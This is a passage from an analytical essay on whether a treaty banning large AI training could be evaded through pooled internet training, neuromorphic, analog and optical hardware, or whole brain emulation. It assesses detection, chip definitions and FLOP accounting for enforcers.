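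Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores, is even easier to spread out. Most of the work is generating attempts, which a machine can do alone using a copy of the model that is two to five updates old. The startup Prime Intellect trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way in a run called INTELLECT-2, which coordinated more than 800 machines. Generating attempts took four times as much computation as updating the model. Kryś and colleagues note that the finished model seems to do worse than the one it started from, although the cause may be the training recipe rather than the pooling. A guardian should still pay attention to this method because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for a large part of a model's abilities.

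The newest methods also remove the need for machines to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, merges one twenty-fourth of the model at each step, using whichever learners have sent updates by then. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that fails misses some merges and catches up later.

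To test this, the researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, 88% of the chips' time went into useful work, compared with 58% for the best version of ordinary training. The method also works with mixed generations of chips and with chips that are idle for only part of the day. Google developed it for its own data centres, and it needs the syncer, but volunteers' machines have the same problems to a greater degree.

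### What pooling costs in quality

When machines train separate copies of a model, the copies diverge, and averaging them gives a worse model than training a single copy throughout. Epoch AI estimates from published DiLoCo experiments that going from one node to eight worsens the model as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduces effective computation by another factor of 1.5, the penalty for N nodes is about N^0.195, which is 6 for 10,000 nodes. A pool of 10,000 machines would then do the work of about 1,700 in one data centre.

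Extrapolating from eight nodes to 10,000 is a very long stretch, and newer results suggest that the penalty may be smaller for large models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that eight learners matched ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and that their method compares better as models grow. In Google's tests on its Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with the old one. These results are good for a company with eight data centres, but they are weak evidence about a pool of thousands of nodes.

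Pools also waste some of their hardware's capacity. The pool in *Agora* processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a comparable cluster of H100s. Its model came close to a reference run in a data centre, but the reference used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure any quality lost to compression.

### The runs so far

The table lists the main pooled runs that trained a model from scratch. The FLOP figures are estimates based on the standard approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, except for Pluralis-8B, whose operator measured the total.

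| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | invited; up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | invited |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | open; at least 70, with up to 20 contributing at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | open; 330 machines, about 60 at a time, plus the operator's |

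Covenant-72B was the first of these to produce a model comparable to a respectable data-centre model of similar size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Lidin and colleagues measured 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is about what guessing would give. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the best pooled model of early 2026 was roughly level with a good open model almost three years old.

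The communication worked well. Participants computed for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates over connections no faster than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. They did not have to trust one another, because a program called a validator tested a sample of the updates on small amounts of text to see whether each one improved the model, and chose which ones to include.

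But Covenant-72B ran on data-centre chips, not home computers. Each participant was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are each more than twice as fast as an H100. Eight B200s slightly exceed the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so the agreement would have required every participant to move its chips to a monitored facility.

Pluralis-8B, the model trained in *Agora*, comes closer to training by volunteers at home. The startup Pluralis Research admitted almost only consumer and workstation graphics cards, and the run continued for 40 days while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once, the model briefly got worse but recovered within a few thousand training steps.

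Even so, a typical household could not have joined. Pluralis required 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, which suggests that many contributors were using servers. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages, which had about 30% of the computing power, on its own machines and supplied some of the machines for each stage in between.

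The machines had a combined theoretical speed of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, equal to 40 H100s. On the treaty drafters' assumptions, a single cluster of 16 H100s could do as much computation as the entire 40-day run in about three weeks, so for now a pool of consumer cards delivers less computation than one small cluster.

### How large a pool could become

Epoch AI finds that the computation used by decentralised training projects has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The computation used by frontier training runs grew about 5-fold a year. At the end of 2025, the largest pooled runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years.

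The 2026 runs in the table are behind that schedule. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used less than INTELLECT-1 had in 2024. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and Pluralis deliberately excluded most data-centre chips to test its system under hard conditions. Still, the runs suggest that early growth was fast partly because it started from almost nothing.

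The world's stock of AI chips in late 2025 was equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of it. It is much less clear how many chips their owners would lend, so Epoch AI looked at how much computing power other pooled projects had gathered.

The largest volunteer project is Folding@home, whose members lend their computers to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. In 100 days at that rate, a pool could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-4 took. Kryś and colleagues count 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPUs at the peak, but warn that protein simulation and AI training are too different for a direct conversion. In raw speed, the whole network equalled only about 2,400 H100s, and the quality penalty would reduce its effective speed further. If the N^0.195 rule held for 280,000 machines,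 which is doubtful, the penalty would be about 11-fold, and the 100 days would be worth about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a data centre, a little less than training DeepSeek-V3 took.

Bitcoin is mainly a guide to how much money a decentralised network can attract. Its specialised chips cannot train neural networks, but their owners have put about $30 billion into hardware and buildings because the network pays them. The same money could have built an AI site of about a gigawatt, which Epoch AI thinks could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, several times the compute used for Grok 4. Participants in the Covenant-72B training run already received rewards through a blockchain, so a paid pool is realistic. However, Epoch AI took its cost figure from IREN, a company that runs industrial mining sites. If a paid AI network grew in the same way, much of its hardware would be in large buildings, where a guardian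 could find it.

Epoch AI concludes that pooled training at frontier scale is technically feasible, but that the developers pursuing it are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. Companies that can afford data centres have little reason to train over the internet, and the enthusiasts who want to train that way have far less money.

### When a ban freezes the frontier

This conclusion is convincing for an open race, in which a pool has to catch up with a frontier that grows 5-fold a year, but a ban would stop that growth. If pooled runs kept growing 20-fold a year while the largest data-centre runs stayed the same size, the 1,000-fold gap would close in about 2.3 years. A pool could break the law without closing the gap, since Covenant-72B, a pooled run with a public invitation to join, reached almost half of the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A ban would also give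 developers who lost the use of large data centres a new reason to pool computing power.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that small sites pooling their computing power could exceed the training limits that governments and researchers have proposed. Rahman recommends chip registries, limits on memory as well as computing speed, and whistleblower programmes.

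On the other hand, a ban would remove much of what made pooled training grow. By mid-2025 the startups in this field had raised about $145 million, by Kryś and colleagues' estimate, and they recruited participants openly. A forbidden project could not advertise for volunteers without alerting the guardian, and each new participant could inform on it. If the guardian also limited chip production, the pool would have to rely on ageing hardware. A pool of independent owners is therefore likely to be either small or well known. A single owner with many sites does not have to recruit strangers but still has to obtain chips, which is why registries and sales records matter so much.

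Low-communication training lets people use chips that are far apart, but it does not reduce the total computation that a model needs. A pool that barely exceeds the limit becomes a route to superintelligence only if algorithms improve enough or the pool keeps growing for many years. Pooled training therefore looks like a minor threat at the start of a ban and a more serious one if the ban lasts for decades.

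### Watching small owners

Today's pools still depend on a few central services, so a guardian could act against those before turning to people's homes. In *Agora*, a single server controls which machines may join, and its operator can expel a machine by refusing to renew its credentials. Covenant-72B relied on a validator, one blockchain and Cloudflare's storage service. Closing any of these would at least have interrupted the run. Few people build such systems, and they are easy to identify because they publish papers about their work.

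This may not last, because the developers say they want to build a network in which the machines admit, check and coordinate one another, with no server for anyone to close. Kryś and colleagues found that nobody had fully achieved this by 2025, but they warn that there might be no way to shut down such a network, either while it trains a model or while it runs the finished one.

If closing the central services fails, the guardian has to look for the participants, and most monitoring tools are poorly suited to finding them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to working. The most mature is the billing and usage records that cloud companies already keep, but these don't cover machines that people own themselves, and no single company's records cover the whole of a job spread across several. Power monitoring can find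 large clusters, but a gaming computer uses less electricity than many heaters. Meters built into the chips would work anywhere in principle, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to spread them widely enough, and they would not cover the cards that people already have.

Internet providers can see how much data a household sends and to which addresses, and several providers that combined their records might recognise machines training a model together. Low-communication training makes this harder because it produces less traffic. The providers would also have to monitor all their customers to find the few taking part.

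Even a good detector would mostly flag innocent people. In cooperative data centres, software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity has reached 95% accuracy. Suppose a detector checked a million home computers with powerful graphics cards, 1,000 of which belonged to a forbidden pool, and was wrong 5% of the time about both groups. With these invented numbers, it would correctly flag 950 computers and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2% of the flagged computers would belong to the pool. The owners of the rest would be playing games, editing video or training small models that the agreement allows. To tell them apart, the guardian would need to inspect the computers themselves, which hold people's letters, photographs and medical records.

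The agreement would also burden people who are not hiding anything. Pluralis-8B used 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would have needed advance approval from on-site inspectors, but "on-site" has no clear meaning for 330 machines belonging to many different people. In practice, the rule would probably end open pooled training above 10^22 FLOP. Kryś and colleagues expect such training to have benefits, including models that their users own together and models that learn from private records without the records leaving their owners' computers.

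A guardian could accept some risk and leave small machines alone, as the drafters do with single H100s. It could then rely on chip registries, informants and action against organisers. That would probably be enough as long as a dangerous model still takes a large pool of computers. If a few hundred home computers were ever enough, enforcing the mandate would require something much closer to the worldwide surveillance that Goertzel proposed for his Nanny.

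## Neuromorphic, analog and optical hardware

Pooled training can use GPUs outside data centres, but it still needs them. People could also build AI on other kinds of hardware, most of which save energy by moving less data. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, fetching a number from separate memory, as a GPU does, takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as calculating with it on the chip. Many of the alternatives store a model's parameters where they use them, as synapses do.

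As of late 2026, nobody has trained a competitive language model on neuromorphic, analog or optical hardware. This hardware still matters to a blocking mandate because some of it could run AI while producing little heat, using chips made in older factories, and performing none of the floating-point operations that the draft agreement limits.

### Spiking chips

A neuromorphic chip contains circuits that imitate neurons and usually communicate through spikes, as neurons do. A typical circuit works like this:

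1. When a spike arrives, the circuit adds the weight of that connection to a running total.
2. Between spikes, the total slowly leaks away.
3. If the total reaches a threshold, the circuit sends a spike to the neurons it connects to and resets its total.
4. It then ignores new input for a short time, which, as Live Science's *China's Darwin Monkey is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* explains, limits how often it fires and saves power.

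A neuron that receives no spikes does almost nothing. If only one neuron in a hundred is active, the chip performs about a hundredth of the additions it would need if all of them were active.

Intel's Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. Its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips support up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on at most 2,600 watts, less than four H100s draw. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey has 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2,000 watts, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later machine from the same university that puts 64 of these chips on a single 30-centimetre wafer, with 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses on 100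 watts. The team used it to simulate zebrafish and mouse brains. Neuron counts are a poor measure of what these machines can do.

The energy savings also depend heavily on how rarely the network's neurons fire. DarwinWafer can perform up to 64 trillion synaptic operations per second, or 0.64 trillion per second per watt, where one operation is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second per watt. The H100 therefore uses less energy per operation, so the wafer saves energy only if each spike replaces several ordinary calculations.

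The best evidence on language models comes from Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They adapted a 370-million-parameter model to avoid matrix multiplication and ran it on Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it had up to three times the throughput of Transformer models on a small GPU and used half the energy. The test covered running a model, not training one, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 1,800 times as many parameters.

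Training is harder because a spike either happens or does not. The usual training methods rely on gradients, but in a spiking network a slight change to a weight usually has no effect at all, and occasionally it adds or removes a whole spike. Engineers have two main ways around this:

- They can train an ordinary network and convert it. A value of 0.7 might become seven spikes in ten time steps. Finer values need more steps, so accuracy costs time.
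- They can pretend during training that the threshold is a smooth slope, which gives a usable "surrogate" gradient. SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with up to 216 million parameters, came out of research on direct training, and its developers reported about five times lower energy use on neuromorphic hardware.

Some chips can also train neural networks themselves. Loihi 2 has circuits for this, and researchers have used SpiNNaker2, a chip developed in Dresden and Manchester, to train a spiking network to recognise spoken commands. The networks trained this way are tiny. The survey concludes that no current neuromorphic chip can run a frontier-scale language model and predicts that the technology will be useful first for small models on portable devices.

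Memory may be less of an obstacle than that conclusion suggests. If each synapse could hold one parameter with enough precision, six Hala Points could store all of DeepSeek-V3 and would draw under 16 kilowatts. Nobody has shown that such a model would work on them. Storing the brain's 10^14 synapses would take about 780 Hala Points and 2 megawatts, as much power as 2,900 H100s use.

### Arrays that multiply with currents

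Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. An analog array does this with a grid of memory cells whose conductance, the ease with which current flows through them, represents the weights. The inputs are voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals its voltage times its conductance, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up because they flow into the same wire. Here is an array with four cells:

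| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 microsiemens | 20 microsiemens |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 30 microsiemens | 5 microsiemens |
| Current at the bottom | 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 microamps | 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5 microamps |

A digital chip would have to fetch four weights and do four multiplications and two additions. The array does all the arithmetic at once, and one with a thousand rows and a thousand columns would do a million multiplications at once. For negative weights, designers can use pairs of cells and subtract one cell's current from the other's.

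The weakness is precision. If the cell meant to have a conductance of 30 microsiemens has 33, the first column gives 5.3 microamps, 6% too much. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, trace such errors to noise, differences between cells and flaws in the surrounding circuits. The errors can also build up, which *Transcending resistive memory noise constraints for high-precision analogue computing* describes as especially severe in models that generate their output over many steps, because each step starts from the errors of the last.

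The strongest reply so far comes from a group at Peking University. In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) solved equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b a known list of numbers and x the unknown. Their circuit first finds a rough x in one step. In one test, these rough answers were off by 19% on average, or about 2.4 bits of precision. A second set of arrays then calculates how far Ax is from b, and the first circuit solves for a correction. The cycle repeats, adding about 3 bits of precision each time.

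The second set of arrays has to be exact, but each cell stores only 3 bits. Zuo and colleagues therefore split each 12-bit number into four 3-bit slices, stored the slices in separate arrays and combined the results digitally. Slicing longer numbers the same way, they solved problems with 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision, comparable to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Precision requires extra work, however. One problem with a 4 × 4 matrix took three cycles and 288 array multiplications. Each cycle also needs converters between analog and digital signals. Zuo and colleagues estimate that their approach could offer 1,000 times the throughput of the best digital processors and 100 times the energy efficiency at the same precision. Peking University (2025) says that future improvements could bring the speed advantage over chips such as the H100. The circuit that ran used 8 × 8 arrays on a circuit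 board controlled by a personal computer.

Other developers work on the memory cells. In phase-change memory, heat switches a material between a glassy and a crystalline state, which conduct electricity differently. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes a cell that gives more precise readings because it uses less of this material and has a conducting liner beside it. Others change the software. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) proposes protecting the part of a language model's working memory that stores earlier text from noise.

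Another team at Peking University made use of one of the flaws. The conductance of a phase-change cell drifts after it is set, but the drift is predictable for a limited time, so the team used it to carry out part of the calculation when solving differential equations. According to Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026), the chip takes 2.12 milliseconds per step and reconstructed the folded surface of a brain 478 times faster than a GPU. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, identifies the GPU as NVIDIA's A100, which came out in 2020. The chip's advantage over specialised accelerators was 4 to 36 times. These gains are large, but they come from a task that suits the chip unusually well and do not show that it could run a language model faster.

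### Computing with light

Light can be used to multiply too. A panel that lets through 40% of a beam multiplies its brightness by 0.4. Several beams falling on one sensor add up, as currents do in a wire. Another common design splits laser light between two paths, delays the light in one slightly, and lets the beams interfere. The delay sets how much light leaves by each exit.

The multiplication itself takes very little energy, but the 2026 survey finds that converters, modulators and sensors use most of the energy and space in an optical processor and limit its speed. There is also no practical optical memory, so a language model's weights would have to stay in electronic memory, and fetching them would take as much energy as it does now. The survey notes that the nearest market for companies in this field is communication. Lightmatter, valued at $4.4 billion in October 2025, now mainly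 offers optical links between chips, which help ordinary GPU clusters.

Microsoft's analog optical computer is designed to avoid most of the conversions. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues describe it in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*. They built it from 16 tiny lamps, panels of adjustable pixels that represent the weights, and 16 sensors. Analog electronics process the sensor signals and set the brightness of the lamps for the next round. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the machine repeats the process until the signals stop changing.

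This repetition also reduces the effect of noise. Suppose each round halves a number and adds 1. Wherever the number starts, it approaches 2, because each round halves its distance from 2. If noise pushes it to 2.2, the next two rounds bring it to 2.1 and then 2.05. The optical computer does something similar with 16 numbers at a time, so a disturbance in one round tends to shrink in the next.

Microsoft's experimental optical computer holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small models in turn. With 256 weights at 9-bit precision, it recognised handwritten digits about 95% of the time. An ordinary computer trained the model on a digital copy of the machine and ran the first and last layers. The first layer has 12,544 weights, so the optical part contained only about 2% of the network. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Experimental Computer Could Run AI Workloads With Less Energy*, Francesca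 Parmigiani, who leads the team, describes the machine as "not a general purpose computer".

Kalinin and colleagues expect a version with 100 million weights to perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second on 800 watts, over 100 times as many operations per watt as a leading GPU. That version would have about 400,000 times as many weights as the present machine holds at once, so the projection is best read as a design target.

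### Thermodynamic chips and living neurons

Ordinary chips use enough energy to keep random electrical noise from affecting their results. Thermodynamic or probabilistic chips use the noise to produce random samples, which many AI methods need. In one design, each element flips randomly between 0 and 1, with odds set by its input. Connections between elements make some combinations more likely. A combination x with energy E(x) occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E(x)/T), where T sets the strength of the noise. Training adjusts the connections until the likely combinations resemble the data, after which the chip generates new examples by fluctuating.

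In 2025 the startup Extropic estimated from simulations that such chips could generate small, simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. Normal Computing, another startup, built a circuit of eight coupled oscillators that can invert small matrices. Both tasks are far simpler than running a language model.

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, computes with living cells. In 2022 its researchers grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. The electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and the activity of the neurons moved the paddle. The neurons received a regular signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. Rallies became longer within minutes. Since 2025 the company has sold the CL1, a device that keeps such a culture alive for up to six months.

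Unlike Microsoft's optical computer, the cultured neurons that played Pong do the learning themselves. But a human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons as that culture, and nobody knows how to arrange more neurons into a useful structure. The owner also cannot copy what a culture has learned, and loses it when the cells die. A guardian has little reason to worry about these devices at their present size.

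### Running models and training them

The table compares the machines with the best-documented results.

| Machine | Size | Demonstrated use | Power | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 128 billion synapses | research on spiking networks | up to 2,600 W | Intel 4 |
| DarwinWafer | 6.4 billion synapses | simulations of animal brains | 100 W | 22 nm |
| Microsoft's optical computer | 256 weights at a time | running small digit and clothing classifiers | 800 W projected for 100 million weights | consumer-grade parts |
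| Peking University's equation solver | matrices up to 16 × 16 | solving equations to 24 bits | 100 times better efficiency projected | 40 nm |
| Peking University's phase-change chip | 0.28 square millimetres of arrays | reconstructing brain surfaces | much lower than specialised accelerators | 40 nm |

None of these results involved training a large model. Training is harder for analog hardware than running a finished model, partly because every update has to change the cells, and writing to them is noisy. The updates are also very small, and an imprecise cell may not register them. If a cell has eight possible levels, for example, a change of a hundredth of a level has no effect unless a digital computer adds up many such changes and applies them together.

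Zuo and colleagues mention a possible use in training. Some training methods solve matrix equations to choose better adjustments to a model's weights, but developers rarely use them at scale because solving the equations takes so much computation. A fast solver could make these methods practical. But the largest matrix in the experiments had 256 entries, and the methods would need far larger ones.

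Software is another obstacle. GPU programmers have had well-tested tools for years, while many of the newer chips need their own programs and sometimes their own kinds of model, so a developer who wants results soon will choose GPUs. A ban would change that choice by making GPUs illegal or risky to use in large numbers, but it would not improve the alternatives.

### Counting operations without floating-point numbers

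Limits on AI training need a measurable quantity. As Ansari describes, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The Act defines these as operations involving floating-point numbers, a particular digital format. Analog currents and spikes are not in that format, so a developer who trained a model entirely on analog or spiking hardware could argue that the training used zero FLOP.

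The Act can also cover the model if the European Commission designates it, based on criteria including its number of parameters and the estimated cost, time or energy of its training. Energy is a poor criterion for these machines because they are designed to use little of it.

The US export rule for advanced chips, known as 3A090, is easier to adapt. It rates a chip by multiplying twice its peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The rule's list of covered chips includes neural and in-memory processors. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same formula to define an H100-equivalent, counting steps in trillions per second. This gives an H100 a rating of 15,840.

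This works reasonably well for machines that multiply matrices. Microsoft's present machine performs 256 multiplications every 20 nanoseconds with 9-bit numbers, giving it a rating of about 0.23, or one 69,000th of an H100. The planned 800-watt version would be rated at 3.2 million, which is about 200 H100-equivalents and more than 12 times the largest cluster the treaty allows without monitoring. The formula would therefore cover the planned machine, if the treaty's other definitions let an inspector apply it.

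The number of bits is harder to determine for an analog chip than for a digital one. A digital chip's number formats are part of its design, but Zuo and colleagues increased the precision of an analog calculation from 2.4 bits to 24 by repeating it. An inspector could rate the same arrays as 3-bit or 24-bit hardware, although the more precise answer takes longer to produce.

The draft treaty measures the total size of a training run by either the actual operations in whatever format the developer uses or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Counting actual operations can give an absurdly high total. The 288 array multiplications for the 4 × 4 problem involved about 8,000 individual multiplications and additions, but a digital computer can solve the same problem with about 75. The analog developer's count would therefore be more than 100 times a GPU user's for the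 same result.

Spiking chips could be undercounted instead. If one synaptic operation counts as one FLOP, DarwinWafer equals 6% of an H100, and the unmonitored limit would allow 250 wafers. If a spike does as much useful work as 100 FLOP, the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, one wafer equals more than six H100s, and the limit would allow only two. The right figure depends on the network and on how many neurons are silent, and the inspector cannot learn either from the chip alone.

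Machines that reach an answer by settling, such as the equation solver's first circuit, are the hardest to rate because they have no separate steps to count. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result showing that digital computers and realistic analog ones can compute exactly the same things. In principle, an inspector can therefore always ask how many digital operations would give the same answer, but the number depends on the digital method used. Solving 1,000 equations by standard elimination takes about 670 million operations, while a method that improves a guess over ten rounds might take 20 million.

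Ulmann and colleagues also explain that running time is a bad measure of analog work because the same circuit with faster components traces the same curve of voltages in less time. They prefer to measure the length of the curve. That length is a sound basis for theory, but an inspector would need to know the program and the signals to use it, and it converts only very loosely to digital operations.

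A limit on memory would be simpler, because an inspector can count the weights a device can store, whether they are digital numbers, conductances or synapses. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold about 1.3 trillion one-byte weights. If each synapse counts as one byte, ten Hala Points would have the same capacity, and every machine in the table has less. Rahman already recommends memory limits for pooled computing, and they seem more useful here. A small, fast machine could still fetch its weights from ordinary memory, so the guardian would have to count that memory as well.

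### Older factories

The draft treaty's 28-nanometre rule covers most of the digital spiking chips but exempts chips made with older processes. DarwinWafer's chips and SpiNNaker2 use 22-nanometre processes, and Akida, a commercial chip for small devices, uses a 28-nanometre process.

Both of Peking University's analog chips are made on a 40-nanometre process, so they fall outside the definition. Digital chips benefit greatly from smaller transistors because they need many for each multiplication. In an analog array, a single memory cell can do a low-precision multiplication. An older process fits fewer cells on each chip, but the array keeps that advantage. Microsoft's optical computer is even further from the definition because its lamps, pixel panels and sensors are not processors.

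The gap matters because the treaty relies on a narrow supply chain. Most AI chips are made with TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three factories can run. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories making chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Older production lines are much more common and make chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. If those lines could make useful AI hardware, the guardian would lose its best chokepoint.

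The drafters could close the legal gap by removing the 28-nanometre condition and relying on performance and memory alone. They already write that AI chips may include repurposed hardware and that no clear line separates them from other chips. Enforcement would be harder, because inspectors would have to visit many more factories. Inspectors could concentrate on factories that add resistive or phase-change materials to their chips, but manufacturers also use these materials for ordinary data storage.

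### Less power and less heat

Electricity use and heat are among the main signs of a hidden data centre. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. With hardware 100 times as efficient, the same training would use 1.5 kilowatts, which is less than many electric kettles use and too little for infrared cameras on satellites to detect.

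Microsoft's projection of 800 watts for about 200 H100-equivalents implies an even larger change, to only 4 watts each. A cluster of 10,000, the size at which Scher and colleagues still consider satellites very useful, would draw 40 kilowatts instead of 7 megawatts. Forty kilowatts is what 57 H100s use today, and the treaty's drafters already expect a cluster that small to be hard to find.

These figures apply only to running models, however. The large training runs that the treaty bans would still need GPUs, so the stage that the guardian most wants to detect would still produce heat. A hidden group could train a model on GPUs for a few months and then move it to low-power machines, but the guardian would already have had a chance to notice the training.

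Reinforcement learning weakens this protection. In the pooled run INTELLECT-2, four-fifths of the computation went into generating attempts. This only requires running the model, so low-power hardware could in principle do it, and a group with a fixed number of GPUs could then conduct a run five times as large. The whole run would count under the treaty, but the guardian's satellites would detect only the heat from the GPUs.

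Low-power hardware would also make finished models harder to control. Kalinin and colleagues cite an estimate that running models accounts for 90% of the energy used in commercial AI. Somebody who already had a dangerous model could run many copies of it on efficient machines without a conspicuous building or electricity bill. According to the draft treaty's commentary, checking whether somebody is creating a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

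The drafters point out that more efficient chips make a data centre easier to conceal, and their treaty restricts research into designing such chips. As written, the research restriction may miss a 40-nanometre analog array for the same reason that the chip limits do, though a separate restriction on making "AI-relevant" chips might cover it. Extending the rules to all efficient analog hardware would also restrict work with ordinary uses. Zuo and colleagues tested their solver on separating the signals of many mobile phones, and Microsoft's team used its machine to reconstruct a medical image and settle financial transactions.

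## Whole brain emulation: scanning, modelling and running a brain

Chips that imitate neurons have so far needed a trained network to run. Whole brain emulation would copy the network from a brain instead. Researchers would map a brain's neurons and synapses, work out how those parts behave, and run the model on a computer. If this worked for a human brain, the computer would have human-level intelligence without a training run and without anyone knowing how intelligence works. By late 2026 researchers had complete wiring maps of worms and fruit flies, but no faithful emulation of either.

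### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, following the field's first roadmap, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain when it gets the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation gives the same outputs because its internal states cause one another as the brain's do, down to some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation of the writer. If asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either recall the holiday or report that it couldn't.

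The researchers' web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives the minimum for an emulation. The model has to:

- include nearly all of the brain's neurons (at least 95% in the summary, 90% in the full report)
- follow an accurate map of the synapses
- distinguish between types of cell
- represent each neuron at least as a "point neuron", a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires
- run on the time scale of spikes, which is thousandths of a second

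A model can meet all of these criteria and still predict the brain badly, so its accuracy needs separate tests. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating errors smaller than the brain's own variation when it repeats the same task.

The list does not include learning. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the project, also requires the changes in wiring that come with experience, hormones and similar chemical signals, and some cells other than neurons. No existing model has all of these. His stricter standard is the one that matters for a blocking mandate, since a mind that cannot form memories could hardly carry out a long plan.

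### Mapping the wiring

The first step takes in a dead brain and produces a connectome, the map of its neurons and synapses:

1. Chemicals fix the tissue so that it keeps its structure.
2. A machine cuts it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick.
3. Electron microscopes photograph every slice.
4. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice.
5. People correct the places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one.

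The process destroys the brain. It also leaves out much of the chemistry, because electron microscopes produce grey images that show little about which signalling molecules a synapse uses.

Expansion microscopy can add that information. Researchers swell the tissue with a water-absorbing polymer until light microscopes can resolve its synapses, and mark particular proteins with coloured dyes. One team expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode, so software can recognise pieces of the same cell. The barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

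The first connectome, of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, came out in 1986 after 15 years of work. About ten more worm maps have followed. A map of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, came out in 2024 after 33 person-years of checking. The newest map covers the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, including the nerve cord that controls its legs and wings. Google, which worked with the research institute HHMI Janelia and others, announced it in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The map has about 166,700 neurons, and anyone can download it, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

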